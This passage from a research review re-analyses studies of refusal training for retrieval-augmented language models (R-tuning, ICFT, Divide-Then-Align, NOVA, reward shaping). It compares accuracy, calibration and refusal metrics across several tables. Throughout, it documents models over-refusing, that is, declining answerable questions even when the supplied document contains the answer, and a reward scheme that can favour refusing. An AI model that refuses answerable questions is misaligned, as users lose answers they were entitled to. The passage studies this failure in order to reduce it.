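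| 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | ICFT(n) | 0.787 | 0.573 | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | ICFT(pn) | 0.820 | 0 | 0 | 0.085 |

With ten irrelevant documents, R-tuning improved overall accuracy and refusal F1 but worsened over-refusal and the Brier score. ICFT(n) improved all four measures. ICFT(pn) had the best Brier score, although it never refused. Zhou and colleagues conclude that better refusals do not necessarily bring better calibration or accuracy.

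### What the models gained and lost

Every model's published rates are consistent with the same 300-question test as before, in which Qwen should answer 152 questions and refuse 148. The next table gives the counts with ten irrelevant documents and includes a hypothetical model that refuses everything. The last column is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, which is the score for λ = 1.

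| Model | Correct | Wrong | Proper refusals | Over-refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32 | 159 | 55 | 54 | −127 |
| R-tuning | 25 | 60 | 112 | 103 | −35 |
| ICFT(n) | 100 | 73 | 86 | 41 | 27 |
| ICFT(pn) | 129 | 171 | 0 | 0 | −42 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 148 | 152 | 0 |

R-tuning's higher overall accuracy came entirely from refusals, since its correct answers fell from 32 to 25. It refused 76% of the questions it should refuse but also 68% of those it should answer, so it had learned little about which questions to refuse. A model that refused everything would have an overall accuracy of 0.493, higher than R-tuning's, and a refusal F1 of 0.661, higher than any trained model's. The rise in F1 from 0.341 to 0.579 is therefore weak evidence that the model got better at choosing which questions to refuse.

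ICFT(n) was a real improvement. It refused 58% of the questions it should refuse and 27% of those it should answer, and it gave three times as many correct answers as the untrained model. It is the only model in the table with a positive score. But this condition favored it, because its training prompts, like the test prompts, contained only irrelevant documents. Similarly, R-tuning was trained on prompts without documents, and it had the highest refusal F1 when the test prompts contained none.

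In that condition, R-tuning improved the Brier score from 0.245 to 0.191 without improving the answers. Correct answers fell from 120 to 96 and wrong ones from 172 to 147. If the untrained model had refused 49 more questions at random, it would have lost about 20 correct answers and avoided 29 wrong ones, which is slightly better. Of the R-tuned model's 49 additional refusals, 33 were proper, but it also gave more wrong answers to questions it should have known, 51 compared with 33. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model loses some knowledge as R-tuning makes it better at expressing refusals.

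### Why R-tuning's Brier score worsened

These Brier scores include refusals, unlike the scores for untrained models in the previous section. The published figures are consistent with counting a proper refusal as correct and an over-refusal as wrong. With ten irrelevant documents, untrained Qwen scored 0.261 on its answers alone and 0.325 with refusals included, so the refusals alone must have averaged about 0.44. Half of Qwen's refusals were proper, so it would get that score if it refused with about 94% confidence.

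The R-tuned model refused 215 of the 300 questions, and only 52% of those refusals were proper. Its score of 0.408 therefore probably reflects unjustified confidence in its refusals more than the calibration of its answers. An earlier version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues supports this reading, showing that the R-tuned model had similar confidence in its proper and improper refusals, while ICFT(n) separated them better.

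The R-tuned model would have scored 0.248 if it had given every response the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Its actual score was much worse, so lower accuracy cannot explain the result. ICFT(pn) would have scored 0.245 on the same basis but actually scored 0.189, so its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. But the responses being compared are all answers for ICFT(pn) and mostly refusals for R-tuning.

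### Refusing when the answer is in the prompt

When one of the ten documents contained the answer, both methods that teach refusal had lower overall accuracy and a worse Brier score than the untrained model.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 259 | 41 | 0 |
| R-tuning | 238 | 41 | 21 |
| ICFT(n) | 193 | 38 | 69 |
| ICFT(pn) | 246 | 54 | 0 |

R-tuning lost 21 correct answers without reducing the number of wrong ones. ICFT(n) lost 66 correct answers and avoided only three wrong ones. It had learned from prompts in which documents never helped, so it often refused even when the prompt contained the answer.

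Overall accuracy misses much of this damage because it counts proper refusals as correct. Zhou and colleagues kept the "should refuse" labels based on what Qwen knew without documents, so 43 of ICFT(n)'s 69 refusals counted as proper. Its overall accuracy fell only from 0.863 to 0.787, while the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 86% to 64%. The untrained model correctly answered 109 of the 148 "should refuse" questions with the same kind of prompt, so most of those 43 refusals were probably mistakes.

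The labels also distort the other measures. ICFT(n) has the highest refusal F1 in this condition, 0.573, because its refusals count as correct even on questions that a document could have helped it answer. If the Brier score uses the same labels, those refusals improve ICFT(n)'s score too, and the true loss of calibration would be larger than the table shows.

### How far the results generalize

The main table covers a single model with about 7 billion parameters and gives one result for each training method. On 300 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of almost 6 percentage points, or about 17 questions. With irrelevant documents, R-tuning raised overall accuracy by 50 questions and ICFT(n) raised it by 99, both well outside that margin. But R-tuning changed it by only 9 questions without documents and 10 with a supporting document, which could be chance. The differences between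 ICFT(p), ICFT(pn) and ICFT(w) are similarly small in most cases.

The results of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues support the finding that R-tuning makes models answer fewer questions correctly, since both groups used other models and much larger test sets. Neither group tested R-tuned models with irrelevant retrieved documents, so the evidence that R-tuning improves calibration without documents but worsens it with irrelevant ones comes from Zhou and colleagues alone.

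### Adding a confidence cutoff after training

Even if a model never refuses, its confidence can be used to decide which answers to reject, as long as it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this by discarding low-confidence answers, using cutoffs chosen on separate questions. The results below are for ten irrelevant documents.

| Model | Overall accuracy alone | With a cutoff | Over-refusal rate with a cutoff |
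|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.290 | 0.437 | 0.770 |
| ICFT(n) | 0.620 | 0.673 | 0.462 |
| ICFT(p) | 0.400 | 0.683 | 0.243 |

With the cutoff, ICFT(p) had about the same overall accuracy as ICFT(n) and a much lower over-refusal rate, although its training contained no refusals. The untrained model still scored below a model that refuses everything, even with the same cutoff method.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a procedure that measures the model's uncertainty without documents, then checks how much the documents change it. If the model seems able to answer without the documents, the system can ignore them. It applies the refusal cutoff only when the model seems unable to answer either with or without them. This raised ICFT(n)'s overall accuracy to 0.729 and lowered its over-refusal rate to 0.176. For ICFT(p), the figures were 0.697 and 0.106. They ran this comparison only with irrelevant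 documents, which the system should nearly always ignore.

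## Do noise robustness and faithfulness to evidence explain the divergences?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the uneven results of fine-tuning to two aspects of how each model handles documents, noise robustness and context faithfulness. Noise robustness is the ability to keep answering correctly when the prompt also contains unhelpful documents, and context faithfulness is the tendency to base an answer on the evidence provided. In their account, teaching a model to refuse changes both, which in turn changes its accuracy and confidence.

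In the earlier example of the 2022 Winter Olympics, a robust model that has memorized the closing date gives it in nearly all of its 16 samples despite the unhelpful documents, so its confidence is high and justified. If the model cannot produce the date from memory but one document gives it, a faithful model uses the document, while a model that has learned to refuse whenever its memory fails may still refuse. Refusal training could therefore improve some refusals but make accuracy and calibration worse.

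### Measuring the two abilities

Zhou and colleagues measure these abilities with two rates that Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, define as follows:

denoising rate = share of questions answered correctly when the model knows the answer but the documents lack it

context utilization rate = share of questions answered correctly when the model doesn't know the answer but the documents contain it

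With the six outcomes labeled A to F, the denoising rate is A/(A + B + C) when all the documents are irrelevant. The context utilization rate is D/(D + E + F) when a document contains the answer.

These formulas reproduce 11 of the 18 published values that we can check against Zhou and colleagues' other results. Six of the seven mismatches are for the untrained model and ICFT(n). With ten irrelevant documents, for example, the formulas give the untrained model a denoising rate of 0.145, but the published value is 0.191. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

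The formulas also show that the denoising rate overlaps with over-refusal. A model can fail to answer a known question correctly only by refusing it or getting it wrong, so

denoising rate = 1 − over-refusal rate − share of known questions answered wrongly.

For R-tuning with ten irrelevant documents, this is 1 − 0.678 − 0.184 = 0.138, which matches the published value. A low denoising rate therefore doesn't show whether the documents misled the model or made it refuse.

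### Ignoring irrelevant documents

The table compares the denoising rates of the six versions of Qwen2.5-7B with their other results for ten irrelevant documents. The "constant confidence" column gives the Brier score each version would have if its confidence in every response equaled its overall accuracy.

| Model | Denoising rate, published | Denoising rate, recalculated | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | Refusal F1 |
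|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.191 | 0.145 | 0.325 | 0.206 | 0.341 |
| R-tuning | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.408 | 0.248 | 0.579 |
| ICFT(n) | 0.632 | 0.572 | 0.216 | 0.236 | 0.601 |
| ICFT(p) | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.204 | 0.240 | 0 |
| ICFT(pn) | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.189 | 0.245 | 0 |
| ICFT(w) | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.217 | 0.248 | 0.156 |

The published denoising rates have a correlation of −0.97 with the Brier scores, so the models that kept more of their correct answers were better calibrated. Differences in accuracy don't explain this, because the correlation is −0.99 after we subtract the constant-confidence score from each Brier score.

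Refusal F1, however, correlates negatively with the denoising rate (−0.58), because the models with the highest denoising rates rarely or never refused. The denoising rate is measured only on known questions, while refusal F1 depends heavily on whether a model refuses unknown ones. Noise robustness might therefore explain differences in calibration, but it cannot explain which models refuse well.

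Even for calibration, the correlation comes from a gap between two groups of models. The four ICFT models have rates between 0.63 and 0.69, and the other two are below 0.2. Only the ICFT models were trained on prompts containing documents, so any other effect of that training could produce the same pattern. ICFT(p) was trained without irrelevant documents, yet it has a higher denoising rate than ICFT(n), which was trained to ignore them, because ICFT(n) refused 41 known questions. ICFT(n) was right on 78% of the known questions it attempted, compared with 66% for ICFT(p), although the questions it refused may have included some of the harder ones.

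The explanation also fits poorly with R-tuning, the method whose effects most need explaining. By the recalculated rates, the untrained model correctly answered 22 of the 152 known questions and the R-tuned model 21. Such a small difference can't account for the rise in the Brier score from 0.325 to 0.408. R-tuning instead replaced wrong answers with refusals on these questions, with wrong answers falling from 76 to 28 and refusals rising from 54 to 103. The R-tuned model's unjustified confidence in its refusals better explains its worse score.

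The results are similar without documents. In this setting, the denoising rate is the share of known questions that a model still answers correctly. R-tuning lowered this rate from 0.579 to 0.444 but improved the Brier score from 0.245 to 0.191. Across the six models, the correlation between the two measures was only −0.33.

We can separate lost knowledge from sensitivity to noise by dividing each model's rate with irrelevant documents by its rate without any. The ratio is 33% for the untrained model, 31% for R-tuning and 86% to 97% for the ICFT models. By this measure, R-tuning left the model about as sensitive to noise as before, and its lower denoising rate came mainly from lost knowledge, as Zhou and colleagues suspected.

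### Using a supporting document

The next table gives context utilization rates with ten supporting documents and with a mixed set of one supporting document and nine irrelevant ones. The Brier scores are for the mixed set. The last column, calculated from the published results, covers only the unknown questions that each model attempted with the mixed set.

| Model | 10 supporting | 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | Brier score | Correct when attempted |
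|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.759 | 0.738 | 0.079 | 74% |
| R-tuning | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.127 | 74% |
| ICFT(n) | 0.750 | 0.591 | 0.164 | 69% |
| ICFT(p) | 0.824 | 0.723 | 0.068 | 72% |
| ICFT(pn) | 0.777 | 0.696 | 0.085 | 70% |
| ICFT(w) | 0.770 | 0.703 | 0.094 | 70% |

Zhou and colleagues write that all the fine-tuned models used the context worse than the untrained model. Their figures show this only for the mixed documents. With ten supporting documents, three of the fine-tuned models did better than the untrained model, and the other two nearly matched it. Even with mixed documents, only ICFT(n)'s drop exceeds the margin of error of about 7 percentage points for 148 questions.

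With the mixed documents, lower context utilization was associated with worse calibration. The correlation between context utilization and the Brier score is −0.94, or −0.80 without ICFT(n). Accuracy explains some of this relationship, since the correlation weakens to −0.72 after we subtract the constant-confidence scores from the Brier scores.

The last column shows that when the R-tuned model attempted an unknown question, it was right as often as the untrained model, so R-tuning did not make it worse at reading documents. Its context utilization rate fell because it refused 11 of the 148 questions. ICFT(n) refused 43. If it had answered those at the untrained model's success rate, it would have given about 32 more correct answers and matched ICFT(w) and ICFT(pn).

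This supports Zhou and colleagues' description of the models refusing questions they can't answer from memory, even when a document contains the answer. But it weakens the idea that poor use of documents is a separate cause of the drop in accuracy after refusal training, since the context utilization rate fell mostly because the models refused.

Joren and colleagues found that models answering Musique questions with retrieved documents gave wrong answers more often than they refused, and that insufficient documents did not explain this tendency.

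All six models compared here are also versions of one model, tested on the same 300 questions. A stronger test would be to change how a model handles documents and then measure refusals, calibration and accuracy.

### Ignoring bad documents and trusting good ones

A model that always relied on memory would ignore every bad document but gain nothing from good ones, and a model that always followed documents would have the opposite problem. Changing a model's general preference for memory or documents therefore improves either noise robustness or faithfulness to evidence and weakens the other, much as a cautious prompt reduces wrong answers but increases over-refusals. To improve both, the model has to tell good documents from bad ones.

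When a model remembers one date and a document gives another, the model sometimes cannot tell whether the document contains an error or its own memory is out of date.

Sun and colleagues tested three existing methods for training models to cope with noisy documents. Each question came with three Wikipedia passages. The table lists the denoising rate, then the context utilization rate, both in percent.

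| Base model and training method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RAAT | 85.8 / 49.9 | 76.3 / 61.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, Ret-Robust | 82.1 / 40.7 | 90.0 / 44.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, ChatQA | 76.0 / 42.0 | 54.5 / 46.8 |

The conflict is clear with RAAT, which made Llama 2 7B better at using documents and worse at ignoring them. Refusals don't explain this, because the model never refused before or after the training. But Ret-Robust improved both rates for Llama 2 13B, so the conflict is not inevitable. Sun and colleagues tested each method on a different base model, so their comparison can't show which method handles the conflict best.

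### Four kinds of question

Sun and colleagues' method, Divide-Then-Align, teaches models to refuse after they have had this kind of training. It sorts questions by whether the model knows the answer and whether the documents contain it. To find out what the model knows, the researchers sample several answers without documents and check whether the share of correct ones exceeds a threshold. They use GPT-4o to check whether the documents contain or imply the answer.

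Noise robustness and faithfulness to evidence both matter. Llama 2 13B could answer 1,978 TriviaQA questions on its own for which the passages lacked the answer, and it could not answer 2,809 on its own for which the passages contained the answer.

| Model knows the answer | Documents contain it | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | Refusal |
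| Yes | No | Correct answer | Refusal, or a wrong answer given with the documents |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | Refusal, or a wrong answer given with or without the documents |
| No | No | Refusal | A wrong answer given with or without the documents, or the correct answer |

In the last row, even the correct answer is a rejected response, because the model could only have guessed it.

The researchers train on 10,000 examples with direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares two responses to the same prompt. They give the loss as

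−log σ(τ × (log probability of preferred response − log probability of rejected response)),

where τ is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the gap between the two grows. A model can widen the gap just by making the rejected response less likely, so the researchers also fine-tune it directly on the preferred responses. Without this addition, the model refused only 3.5% of the questions it should have refused. A third part of the loss trains the model to predict which of the four kinds a question belongs to, but removing it made little difference.

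The next table shows percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, calculated from the published rates. Any answer to a question outside both the model's knowledge and the documents counts as wrong.

| Base model | Before Divide-Then-Align | After | Denoising / context utilization, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46 / 54 / 0 | 42 / 22 / 36 | 68.9 / 52.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52 / 48 / 0 | 49 / 26 / 24 | 76.8 / 45.5 |
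| Llama 3 8B | 43 / 53 / 4 | 46 / 22 / 32 | 62.8 / 48.9 |

All three models gave far fewer wrong answers, and their refusals were selective. If Llama 2 7B had refused 36% of the questions at random, it would have given about 30 correct answers per 100 questions instead of 42. The two Llama 2 models still lost some correct answers. Joren and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 and Mistral models could raise refusals while reducing correct answers.

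Llama 2 7B was the only model for which both the denoising and context utilization rates fell. Both rose for Llama 3 8B, although Sun and colleagues describe lower rates as a trade-off for better refusals.

They also changed the training data for Llama 2 7B, which more directly tests how refusal training affects the use of documents.

| Change to training | Overall accuracy | Denoising | Context utilization | Proper refusals |
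|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 68.9% | 52.8% | 65.0% |
| No questions outside both sources | 48.2% | 84.5% | 64.0% | 0% |
| No questions only the model can answer | 61.7% | 47.9% | 44.5% | 77.7% |
| No questions only the documents answer | 58.6% | 72.1% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Refusal labels based only on documents | 58.9% | 43.4% | 41.7% | 77.3% |
| Refusal labels based only on model knowledge | 45.8% | 39.3% | 23.1% | 71.1% |

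Teaching refusal lowered both denoising and context utilization (first two rows). This supports the first step in Zhou and colleagues' explanation, but refusals again count as failures in both rates. With the full training data, the model refused about 21% of the questions it should have answered, which is more than enough to account for the drop in correct answers.

The last row is relevant to R-tuning and ICFT(n) because its refusal labels, like theirs, are based on what the model knows without documents. These labels cut context utilization from 52.8% to 23.1%. The denoising rate also fell, even though it covers questions that the model was trained to answer, so the model had probably become more cautious in general.

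Sun and colleagues used nine measures, none of which assesses calibration. Their results show that better labels can improve refusals with little loss of correct answers, but not whether better labels also improve calibration.

### Two-stage refusal

When a system is in use, it has no correct answers with which to sort questions into these four kinds. The two-stage method of Zhou and colleagues instead infers the kind from the model's uncertainty without documents and how much the documents change it:

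change = uncertainty with documents − uncertainty without documents.

Suppose we measure a model's uncertainty about a question as the share of its 16 responses that disagree with the most common answer. If uncertainty rises from 1/16 without documents to 10/16 with them, the model can probably answer without the documents, and they have confused it. If it falls from 11/16 to 1/16, the documents have probably supplied the answer. If it is high in both cases, the model probably can't answer on its own and the documents probably don't contain the answer.

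In the first stage, the method applies one threshold to the uncertainty without documents and another to the change in uncertainty. In the second, it applies a refusal cutoff only to questions that the first stage classified as unknown. The researchers chose all the thresholds using separate questions.

The table compares the two-stage method with a plain cutoff on the same models, using ten irrelevant documents. Each cell gives the plain cutoff's result first.

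| Model | Overall accuracy | Refusal F1 | Over-refusal rate | Known questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.437 → 0.523 | 0.570 → 0.590 | 0.770 → 0.282 | 0.145 → 0.104 |
| ICFT(n) | 0.673 → 0.729 | 0.690 → 0.731 | 0.462 → 0.176 | 0.098 → 0.059 |
| ICFT(p) | 0.683 → 0.697 | 0.682 → 0.698 | 0.243 → 0.106 | 0.240 → 0.178 |

Every measure improved for every model. Overall accuracy rose by the equivalent of about 17 of 300 questions for ICFT(n), but only about four for ICFT(p).

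However, the over-refusal rates may not be comparable. The two-stage figures imply that the untrained model correctly answered 61% of the known questions. Its answer F1, which combines answer precision with the share of correct answers not lost to over-refusal, would then be above 0.56 on the 300-question test, but the published value is 0.24. The two-stage rates may come from a different set of questions.

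If the improvement is real, it supports the idea that noise causes some over-refusals, because many of them disappear when the method checks whether the model can answer without documents. The method does not make the model itself more robust, though, and it needs samples both with and without documents. Zhou and colleagues claim that the method gives better-calibrated confidence but report no calibration score for it.

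### NOVA: rules for noisy documents

Liu and colleagues tried to change how the model itself handles documents. After finding that noisy passages made models overconfident, they proposed three rules:

- If the passages include one that supports a wrong answer, the model should fall back on its own knowledge.
- If some passages are irrelevant, its answer and confidence should be the same as they would be without those passages.
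- If no passage is helpful, it should answer as though it had received none.

The rule for misleading passages favors robustness over faithfulness. If the passages disagree and the model's memory is wrong, following the rule means ignoring a passage that contains the right answer. Liu and colleagues say the rule is meant to prevent overconfidence, even when the answer stays wrong.

Their training method, NOVA, starts with HotpotQA questions and three passages for each. The model generates several responses to each question. In each response, it judges the passages individually and as a group, answers the question and states its confidence. The researchers keep only responses with correct judgments and reasoning that applies the rules, and from these they choose the one with the lowest Brier score. They then balance the kinds of noise in the data and fine-tune the model on about 2,000 examples.

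Choosing the response with the lowest Brier score can reward luck. Suppose a model is right half the time on a question and its stated confidence varies from 50% to 95%. The chosen response will usually be a correct one with high confidence, although the calibrated confidence would be 50%. On questions the model always gets wrong, the same procedure correctly favors low confidence.

The table gives average ECE and then AUROC on four question sets with noisy passages. "Labels only" means fine-tuning on the same answers and confidence figures without the reasoning.

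| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | Labels only | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 / 0.605 | 0.314 / 0.667 | 0.353 / 0.686 | 0.266 / 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 / 0.730 | 0.323 / 0.697 | 0.315 / 0.722 | 0.264 / 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 / 0.657 | 0.373 / 0.615 | 0.440 / 0.603 | 0.311 / 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 / 0.654 | 0.388 / 0.571 | 0.517 / 0.573 | 0.344 / 0.723 |

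NOVA improved both ECE and AUROC for all four models. Putting the rules in the prompt reduced ECE, but it also reduced AUROC for three models, so their confidence became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. Training on labels alone did not reduce ECE on average.

The gains carried over to passages from a real search system, where average ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30 and average AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.71. All four models still had an ECE above 0.25, which is unsatisfactory by a standard that Liu and colleagues cite from earlier work.

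Average accuracy stayed the same or improved for three of the four models. Calibration can therefore improve without a matching gain in accuracy. The main results include no measure of refusal, so they don't show whether better calibration would help the models refuse the right questions.

NOVA is the most direct evidence that training a model to handle noise can improve calibration, but it does not isolate noise robustness as the cause, because the training also teaches the model to state better confidence figures. After training, judgments of whether passages were useful became about 10% more accurate for the two standard models and 5% for the two reasoning models. Liu and colleagues caution that this improvement may not be the only reason for the calibration gains.

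They also replaced the original responses with NOVA's for one kind of noise at a time, and ECE fell in each case. NOVA therefore helped with all three kinds, but this test can't establish whether each rule was necessary, because the model that produced the new responses had learned all three rules. Training separate models, each with one rule left out, would test that.

### Rewarding relevant reasoning

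Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to teach Llama 3.2 3B to combine evidence from several documents and refuse when the evidence was missing. A separate ranking model scored how relevant a text was to the question, and part of the reward was

relevance of the model's reasoning − relevance of the most relevant document.

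This part of the reward is positive only if the reasoning is more relevant than any single document, which encourages the model to combine useful documents and leave out irrelevant ones. The full reward also covers correctness, formatting and general writing quality.

The correctness reward gave a proper refusal the same reward as a correct answer, and an over-refusal the same reward as a wrong one. This can encourage over-refusal on hard questions. Suppose the documents have a 30% chance of lacking the evidence and the model's answer has a 20% chance of being correct. Refusing then has the higher expected reward, even though the documents probably contain the evidence.

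The researchers trained one model with the relevance reward and one without it. The table gives averages over four question sets. "Distractors" are irrelevant documents added to the supporting ones.

| Measure | Before training | Without relevance reward | With relevance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, supporting documents | 43.3% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy, with distractors | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |
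| Refused when evidence was missing | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Wrongly refused, supporting documents | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Wrongly refused, with distractors | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |

Both kinds of training made the model much better at refusing when evidence was missing, but also made it refuse many more answerable questions. The relevance reward reduced these over-refusals and improved accuracy, but also led to slightly fewer proper refusals. Since the two trained models differed only in this reward, the comparison is good evidence that better use of documents can improve accuracy and reduce over-refusal at the same time.

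The size of the over-refusal problem is less certain. On StrategyQA with distractors, the model trained with the relevance reward reportedly refused 85.6% of the questions wrongly and answered 34.5% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. On the other three question sets with distractors, wrong refusals averaged 16.9% before training, 31.9% after training without the relevance reward and 19.8% after training with it, so the reward prevented most of the increase.

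Rajapakse and de Rijke describe the refusals as better calibrated, by which they mean that the model refused more often when it should have and less often when it shouldn't have. They did not measure confidence.

They also use a different rule for when a model should refuse. If the documents lack the evidence, they count a refusal as correct even when the model could answer correctly from memory. Zhou and colleagues would call this an over-refusal, and both NOVA and Divide-Then-Align train the model to give the answer instead. A hospital that needs every answer to be based on its own documents might prefer the refusal, while someone asking a general question would probably prefer the answer.
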